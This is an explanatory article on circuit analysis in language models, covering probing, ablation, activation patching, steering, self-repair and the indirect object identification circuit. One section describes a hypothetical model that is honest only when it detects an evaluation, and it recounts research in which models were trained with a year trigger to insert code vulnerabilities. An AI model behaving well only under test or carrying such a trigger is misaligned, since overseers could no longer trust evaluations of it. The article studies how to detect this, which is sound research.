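# Circuit analysis and targeted interventions as explanations of AI model behaviour for alignment

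## What a circuit explanation is and why alignment researchers want one

Circuit analysis tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the few internal parts that produce it and working out how they act together. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody writes down the procedure such a model uses to answer a question. Engineers design the training process, which sets billions of unlabelled numerical parameters. Circuit analysts try to recover the procedure after training, and they test their proposals by changing the model's internals while it runs. The method appeals to researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend,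 because a model can behave well in tests for more than one reason.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, such as the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this example treats each of the eight words as one token. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The layers of the network then update the vector at each position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

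Two kinds of component add to the stream. The first, attention heads, move information between positions. The vector at "is" initially contains no information about Texas. A head computes a "query" from that vector and a "key" from the vector at each position so far, scores every key against the query, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds information from those positions to the stream at "is", in proportion to the weights. A head that puts most of its weight on "Dallas" brings information about Dallas to "is", where the model needs it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads from and what it copies are separable, because different matrices govern each.

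A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block passes each position's vector through a layer of artificial neurons and adds the result back to the stream, without moving information between positions. Researchers credit these blocks with much of a model's factual recall, which here would include the step from Dallas to Texas.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

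$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's heads, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the heads have added to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "is" into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. There were about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. If all has gone well, "Austin" has the highest.

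Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. The last matrix is linear, so the logit for "Austin" is also a sum, with one term for each part. (This ignores a normalisation step that rescales the vector.) This makes transformers convenient to analyse, but the terms alone do not explain the output, because they do not show how the parts depend on each other. For example, a late MLP block may raise the score of "Austin" only because an earlier one added "Texas" to the stream.

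### Circuits as subgraphs

A model's computational graph has a node for each part of the model and an arrow wherever one part's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the arrows between them, which together produce a particular behaviour. In Barez and colleagues' definition, the nodes may be whole components, such as heads and MLP blocks, or they may be features. A feature is, roughly, a direction in the space of a part's activations (the numbers it outputs on a given input) that stands for one concept. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the Dallas example in terms of features, in which a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

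Any handful of nodes makes a subgraph, so the definition alone is easy to satisfy. The explanation is the researchers' claim that these parts, connected in this way, produce the behaviour, and that each has a role one can state. Researchers can use such claims to predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas", then replacing "Texas" with "California" in the middle of the computation should change the answer to "Sacramento". A model that had memorised "Austin" as the answer to this question would also answer correctly but would not respond to the swap, so a table of inputs and outputs would not show the difference between the two.

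Elhage and colleagues studied transformers small enough to follow from end to end, with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and found pairs of heads that continue repeated text. Suppose "Mr Dursley" occurs early in a passage and the model has just reached another "Mr". At the earlier "Dursley", a head in the first layer has already added to the stream a record that the previous token was "Mr". At the new "Mr", a head in the second layer attends to positions with that record, finds "Dursley", and raises its score as the next token. The researchers named the second-layer head an induction head. Their account implies that the mechanism should work regardless of what the words mean, so they tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended to the expected positions.

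The same study gives an example of a mechanism that explains a model's mistakes. In a one-layer model, a single head may raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Because which token the head attends to is determined separately from what it copies, it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". These errors look arbitrary from the outside, but someone who had read the head's matrices could have predicted them.

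### Information present and information used

Probing is older than circuit analysis and takes less work. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's activations. If a probe can recover "Texas" from the residual stream at "is", the information is present there, but this doesn't show that any later part of the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as measuring "information availability in a representation, not causal use".

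In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can recover information from a model that is of no use for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. For models trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data, accuracy was 80 to 83 percent. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, models that started from random word vectors gave accuracies of only 60 to 63 percent. That is still above chance, and in artificial tasks the models also encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as noise.

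A successful probe is weak evidence for a mechanism. To show that the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes with it. They might delete the output of one part of the model, replace it with the same part's output on another input, or push the activations in a chosen direction. Barez and colleagues count a method as mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. A probe can meet these criteria once someone tests the direction it has found by intervening on it.

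### Two models with the same test results

Suppose an auditor asks two language models questions whose answers the auditor already knows, and both models answer honestly every time. In the truth-tracking model, an internal estimate of what is true determines the answer. In the test-detecting model, other parts detect signs of an evaluation, such as stilted wording or a question no real user would ask. The model answers honestly when those signs are present, and otherwise gives whatever answer serves some other goal. A thousand more questions of the same kind would not help the auditor tell the models apart, because each would contain the same signs.

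Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let θ be a model's hidden disposition, and $P_\theta$ the distribution of test data that a model with this disposition would generate. If $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ for a given test, then no rule based only on the data can distinguish θ from θ′. Santos-Grueiro proves that when a model's behaviour may depend on any signal correlated with being tested, a finite behavioural test cannot identify a single disposition. It narrows the possibilities to a class of models that all comply under test but may differ elsewhere. The proof assumes that models are flexible enough to behave conditionally, and it does not estimate how likely any particular model is to do so. Tests still find failures and bound behaviour within the range they cover, but passing them does not establish that a model is aligned.

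Both parts of the imagined case exist. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use better than chance, although the best model fell short of a simple human baseline. Barez and colleagues recount that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built the conditional behaviour in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training then failed to remove the trigger. Later work found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Such probes are useful as an alarm, but they do not explain how the trigger leads to the bad code or what else might set it off.

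Amodei compares judging whether a model is deceptive by its outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A correct account of the model's mechanism would avoid this problem. If analysts found the internal signal for "this is a test" and suppressed it, a model that tracks the truth should give the same answers, while a model that is honest because it detects a test should stop being reliably honest, and the auditor would see the change.

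A circuit explanation helps only if it is correct, and the ambiguity found in a model's behaviour can recur when analysts interpret its parts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might respond to "doctor", which would be a bias, or to "male", which would be ordinary grammar, and those sentences cannot show which. Similarly, if analysts studied honesty only on test questions, a part that seemed to represent truth might represent being tested. They would need inputs or interventions that separate the two. There may not even be a single signal to suppress, since *Xeno-Interpretability* treats awareness of evaluation as a loose collection of partly related phenomena. *Position* (2026), a defence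 of behavioural testing, grants that mechanistic analysis can support strong causal claims about a system, but holds that such findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that apply across settings.

### Reading a network like a program

The modern programme began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that its features connect through weights to form circuits that people can study and understand. One neuron, for instance, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. For neurons that respond to curves, the researchers set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their own description of the mechanism, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They offered circuits as a remedy for the field's lack of agreed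 standards of evidence. A claim about a circuit is falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what an edit to the weights will do. They also acknowledged that statements about circuits are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior".

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to language models the following year. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and said they hoped it might explain present safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) develops the comparison by matching a network's parameters to the compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables.

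The number of possible inputs to a model grows exponentially with their size, so testing cannot cover them all. A programmer who wants to know what a program will do on untried inputs can read its code, which is finite. A model's parameters are also finite, and researchers hope to read them in the same way. In the example of the two models, the part of the test-detecting model that causes its misbehaviour in real use is present in the weights during the test, so reading the weights might reveal it.

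Unlike the variables in a program, which usually have one meaning each, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Size also makes large models hard to explain. Elhage and colleagues had two layers to explain, whereas GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96. They had also made little progress in explaining MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Research groups have since disagreed about whether a complete account of a large model is a sensible goal.

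Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about its circuits. Whether alignment researchers can rely on this depends on three questions that the early studies left open. The first is what researchers can learn about how a model normally works when an intervention changes its output. The second is whether a proposed circuit is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model really does, and specific, meaning that the same parts would not turn up for many other behaviours. The third is what researchers can conclude about the safety of the whole system from a faithful and specific account of one narrow behaviour.

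## Ablation, patching and steering: what each can show

An intervention overwrites a value that a model has computed and lets everything after that point run as usual. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this in the notation of causal theory. Let $A$ be one part of the model, such as an attention head, let $A(x)$ be its activation on the input $x$, and let $y(x)$ be some measure of the output. Then

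$$y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = v))$$

stands for the output on $x$ when a researcher fixes the activation of $A$ at $v$. Parts before $A$ keep their usual values, and parts after it recompute theirs from the altered residual stream. The effect of the intervention is the difference between this output and $y(x)$. Most types of intervention differ only in the choice of $v$.

### Removing a part

Ablation replaces a part's activation with an uninformative value $v$ to see what the model loses. In zero ablation, $v = 0$. This is easy to do, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose one entry of a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers have adapted to that. Setting the entry to 0 removes the information in its variation, but also sends the later layers a value they have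 never received.

Mean ablation sets $v = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}[A(d)]$, the part's average activation over a dataset $D$. In the example this is about 10, so mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. But the average may be a value the part never outputs. For example, if a head outputs −1 or 1 equally often, the mean is 0. Resample ablation avoids this by setting $v = A(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn from the dataset. A single draw gives a noisy result, so researchers usually average the results over several draws.

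Removing any large enough piece of a model does some damage, whether or not the piece has anything to do with the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this with a control. They ablate a proposed set of parts $S$, then a random set $R$ of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

$$\mathrm{necessity}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R \text{ ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(S \text{ ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

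If accuracy is 90 percent in the intact model, 80 percent without $R$ and 35 percent without $S$, the score is 0.5. The experiments used zero ablation, and repeating them with mean ablation supported the same conclusions. Researchers also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to test whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with mean ablation for circuits that choose "are" over "is" after "The parents".

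### One patching experiment, step by step

A head may carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes them all at once. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the head's activation with the one from a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris".

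The researcher begins by choosing a corrupted prompt, here "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions match up. The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that exchanging activations between an English prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that track language, while exchanging them between prompts about two landmarks locates the parts that identify the landmark and recall the fact. Patching cannot find parts that respond in the same way to both prompts. For example, if the prompts are questions about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching will miss the parts that encode that the answer should be a country.

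The researcher then runs the model three times. The first run uses the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. The second uses the corrupted prompt and gives a baseline. The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one part's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If this moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carries information about the landmark that later parts of the model can use.

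To say how far the answer moved, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$, scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the patch has recovered (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3), or half, of the behaviour. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every part of interest and for many pairs of prompts.

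Zhang and Nanda did this for 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Meng and colleagues had earlier corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, and had concluded that factual recall is concentrated in the early-middle MLP blocks. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also saw a clear peak, around layer 16. Swapping the landmark gave a much weaker peak. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many blocks they restored together. They suspect that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data and so disrupts its usual mechanism. In a separate task, an attention head that normally improves performance appeared to reduce it when they used noise.

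The choice of metric also affects what patching shows. Each part of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so it can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. Its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy doesn't reflect any change too small to alter the top answer. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right name is "Mary". Two heads in this model are known to lower the right name's score. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, patching flagged both heads using logit difference but only one using probability.

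Logit difference can also rise when a patch restores nothing. The corrupted run favours "Rome", so a patch that simply damages the model will tend to lower the "Rome" logit. This raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored "Paris". Checking the two logits separately shows whether "Paris" rose or "Rome" fell.

### Necessary or sufficient

The Eiffel Tower experiment copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run is noising. With $x$ as the clean prompt and $x'$ as the corrupted one, the two effects are

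$$\text{denoising: } \; y(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(A = A(x))) - y(x')$$

$$\text{noising: } \; y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = A(x'))) - y(x)$$

Denoising tests whether a part's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose two parts, $a$ and $b$, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score for the right answer depends on them in one of three ways. The table gives the score in each case.

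| Score | Clean run | Corrupted run | Noising $a$ alone | Denoising $a$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 \cdot \max(a, b)$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $4 \cdot \min(a, b)$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2a + 2b$ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the maximum, either part is enough. Noising $a$ changes nothing because $b$ is still 1, which could wrongly suggest that $a$ plays no role. Denoising $a$ restores the full 4, but it would be a mistake to conclude that $a$ alone is the mechanism, since denoising $b$ would also restore it.

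When the output is the minimum of $a$ and $b$, the model needs both. Noising $a$ destroys the output, so a reader might wrongly credit $a$ with the whole behaviour. Denoising $a$ restores nothing, because $b$ is still 0, and the reader might wrongly rule $a$ out. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, says that if the patched output does not change, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". That inference fails here, because the information is in $a$ but has no effect without $b$.

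The same pattern holds in larger circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising parts one at a time finds every input to a minimum-like or additive combination but misses inputs to a maximum-like one. Denoising finds every input to a maximum-like or additive combination but misses inputs to a minimum-like one. A researcher can catch the inputs that either method misses by running both, or by patching $a$ and $b$ together.

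Suppose an auditor suppresses a model's internal signal for "this is a test" and the model still answers honestly. The model may be tracking the truth, or it may have a second signal that serves the same function.

### One connection at a time

The order of the parts affects what patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words are all necessary. Denoising picks out only the neuron, but it would be wrong to infer that the neuron works alone, because its clean activation already reflects what the earlier parts did.

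To learn how the parts connect, researchers use path patching, which changes what one part receives from another and leaves the other connections as they were. Suppose the output depends on $A$ directly and also through a later part $B$, so that $y = f(A, B(A))$. If $a$ is the usual activation of $A$ and $a'$ the replacement, then

$$\text{ordinary patching: } \; f(a', B(a')) - f(a, B(a))$$

$$\text{direct path only: } \; f(a', B(a)) - f(a, B(a))$$

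$$\text{path through } B \text{ only: } \; f(a, B(a')) - f(a, B(a))$$

Ordinary patching measures the total effect of $A$, and patching the direct path alone measures its direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use this distinction to separate two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, $A$ affects the output only through $B$, so patching the direct path has no effect. In the second, $A$ affects the output directly, while $B$ also receives $A$'s signal and boosts or partly cancels it.

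### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations and keeps what was already there:

$$\mathrm{do}(H = H(x) + \alpha v)$$

Here $H$ is typically the residual stream at some layer and position, $v$ is a direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on one class of prompts minus the average on another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies this to prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the classes differ in whether "he" or "she" should follow. It draws $\alpha$ at random from values up to 5.

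If adding $v$ makes the model write "she" after "The king", then later layers respond to that direction at that strength. This is evidence of sufficiency. It does not show that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it, because the researcher supplied the signal. To test that, a researcher can remove the stream's own component along the direction, leaving

$$H(x) - (H(x) \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

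where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. If the model then loses track of gender on ordinary prompts, its usual behaviour depends on that component.

In patching, the replacement value comes from another real prompt, whereas in steering the researcher chooses the strength of the intervention. A strong enough intervention may change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept being steered. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

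### When other parts compensate

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that removing an important part of a model usually did less damage than the loss of that part's direct effect. The expected result was at least as much damage, and probably more, since later parts that rely on the missing one should fail too. The team tested a model with 7 billion parameters from the company's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt they ablated every layer in turn, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the top answer before and after.

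In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 small and suggested that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

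Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Over a million tokens of text, many heads in Pythia-1B, an openly available model, showed partial self-repair, and heads in other model families did too. The amount varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the prediction improved when the head was gone. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one simple mechanism could explain it all.

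They did find two contributors. The first comes from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some smaller $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

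If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that rescaling explains up to 30 percent of self-repair on average.

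The other contributor is a small number of late neurons that counteract the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the pair contributes $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This small drop makes the head look weak, even though no other component has taken over its function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that standing opposition of this kind is the general explanation. On their account nothing switches on to repair the model. Ablation releases a counterweight that was pulling against the ablated part all along. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two stories, so they varied its strength. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement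 was true. They moved these neurons by degrees from their value on a statement towards their value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ the second minus the first, then fixing the neuron at $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its signal and −1 reverses it. For 68 of 81 later units, the contribution varied reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. If these units had switched on only when the signal disappeared, their contributions would have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. For 52 of the 68 units, the contribution moved in the opposite direction to that of the neurons that carried the verdict.

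The dose also shows why the ablation value matters. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement, 2 on the paired false statement and 5 on average across the dataset. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the signal well beyond a full reversal. Two researchers could therefore both report removing the neuron but get very different results.

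In this experiment, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda had estimated. Some of the difference may come from the interventions used, since swapping a neuron's value for its opposite may not necessarily shorten the stream as replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text does. Ahmad and colleagues also studied one main task, measured at a single token, so it is too early to say that all self-repair works this way.

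Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from the other picture, in which some backups lie dormant until the main parts fail. They prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. With the maximum in the toy example, ablating $b$ has no effect while $a$ is present but destroys the output once $a$ is gone. They therefore measure each part's ablation effect with the main parts present and again with them removed, then rank parts by the increase. In GPT-2 small, this method separated the known backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. A counterweight released by the ablation could also show an increase, so the increase does not establish which picture is right. In either picture,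 a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a part is unimportant.

### States the model never reaches

Interventions can produce activations that no real input produces, and training doesn't prepare a model for these. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every replacement value comes from a real input. Suppose two entries of an activation, measured from their averages, always give a point within a circle of radius $r$. One input may give $(r, 0)$ and another $(0, r)$. Copying the first entry of the first activation into the second gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle.

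Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it occurs. It misleads when it activates a pathway that is silent on all ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with two classes of input and three hidden units, one of which outputs

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The sum inside the brackets is 0 for every class A input and −1 or −2 for class B inputs, so this unit outputs 0 for both classes. The average for class A minus the average for class B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this vector to the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the unit outputs 0.5. The other two hidden units stay at 0, so steering changes the network's answer to class A only through this unit, which no real class A input activates.

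Liu and Chen tested whether researchers could detect such cases. In four language models, they planted extra pathways designed to stay inactive on every test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching these pathways off, they could tell which successes depended on them. On the task with "he" and "she", using an altered activation's distance from the nearest natural one as a warning sign did worse than chance at picking out the misleading successes in every model. Holding later neurons within their normal range and checking whether the effect survived worked better, but this test often failed when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

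The test gave mostly reassuring results on models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successful interventions on a verb agreement task failed the test when the researchers used optimisation to find a subspace to patch and barred the search from the subspace that carries the real signal.

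Patching a control position can also help check whether an effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes patching Gemma 3, a Google model, at two neighbouring token positions. The patches disturbed the activations by similarly small amounts, but one recovered 24.3 percent of the model's stated confidence and the other −1.4 percent, so general disruption cannot explain the difference. Given Liu and Chen's results, though, a small disturbance at the patched position does not guarantee that the later computation is the usual one.

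### From an effect to a cause

A successful intervention shows that, on the prompts tested, putting a particular value in a particular part of the model changes a measure by a certain amount. This is a causal fact about the altered model. Explaining how the model normally works requires more, usually the assumption that the effect is a stable property of that part and would be the same if other parts were in a different state.

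*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect that patching assigns to one part of a model also includes that part's interactions with other parts. These interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. They are negligible when the model behaves almost linearly between the two, which is a reason to prefer small, targeted changes.

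Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to a logit difference would still add 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Let $a$ and $b$ be the usual outputs of the earlier and later heads, and $a'$ and $b'$ their replacements. The effect of the later head carries over if

$$[\,y(a', b') - y(a', b)\,] - [\,y(a, b') - y(a, b)\,] = 0$$

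In the toy example, with each part changing from 1 to 0, this quantity is 0 for the sum, −4 for the maximum and 4 for the minimum, so it distinguishes the three mechanisms. Patching one head at a time generally cannot distinguish them, because the first two terms require fixing the outputs of both heads at once.

Kadu and colleagues ran the full test on one connection in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name. The later head's effect changed by a median of 2.62 percent of its typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change. The usual assumption held well for that connection, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it does not show how other connections behave.

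The choice of prompts also limits what a researcher can conclude. A head may be necessary for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" but irrelevant to landmarks that the model recalls in some other way, and patching only on prompts about the Eiffel Tower would not reveal this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts when searching for the parts of a circuit. To confirm the circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything it is supposed to track. The researcher then copies activations from corrupted prompts into every part outside the circuit and checks that the model still shows the behaviour.

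## How parts combine into a circuit: the indirect object example

Attention heads affect one another only through the residual stream. An early head adds a vector to the stream at some position, and that vector affects a later head if the later head's matrices read the directions in which it lies. Each head reads and writes a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many pairs of heads barely interact. Elhage and colleagues call the interaction between two heads composition and distinguish three kinds.

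A head computes a query at the position it writes to, called the destination, and a key at each position it might read from, called a source. It also computes a value at each source, which is the information it will copy if it attends there. Let $x_d$ be the stream at the destination and $x_s$ the stream at one source. Then

$$\text{attention score} = (W_Q x_d)^\top (W_K x_s), \qquad \text{information copied} = W_O W_V x_s$$

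where the four matrices belong to the head and training sets their entries. Suppose an earlier head has added a vector $u$ to the stream. If $u$ is part of $x_d$, it can change the query, and so what the later head looks for. This is query composition. If $u$ is part of $x_s$, it can change the key, and so what the source matches (key composition), or the value, and so what the later head copies (value composition). Query and key composition alter where a head attends. Value composition chains two movements of information together, so the pair works like a single head with a longer reach.

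The smallest useful example is the induction mechanism from the "Mr Dursley" passage, in which two heads compose through the key. The first head's record of the previous token enters the second head's key at "Dursley", where it matches the query from the later "Mr". The value at "Dursley" still carries "Dursley" itself, which the second head copies. Elhage and colleagues also checked this account in the weights. For it to hold, one matrix had to favour matches between identical tokens, and another had to make each attended token raise its own score. By their measure, which they regard as imperfect, all the induction heads rated very high on both.

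### The task and the proposed mechanism

The best-known circuit in a trained language model has 26 attention heads and uses all three kinds of composition. Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found it in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They studied indirect object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates, each with the two names in either order, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

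A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any that appears twice, and answering with what is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does much the same. In their account, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) at the final "to" attend to the second "John" and copy this record. The record changes the queries of the name mover heads, also at "to", so that these heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Name mover heads copy into the output whatever name they attend to.

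Induction heads provide a second route to the same record. The table gives all seven groups as they act on this prompt.

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | records the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | records the same thing by another route |
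| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | copies names if the name movers are missing |

### Tracing the answer backwards

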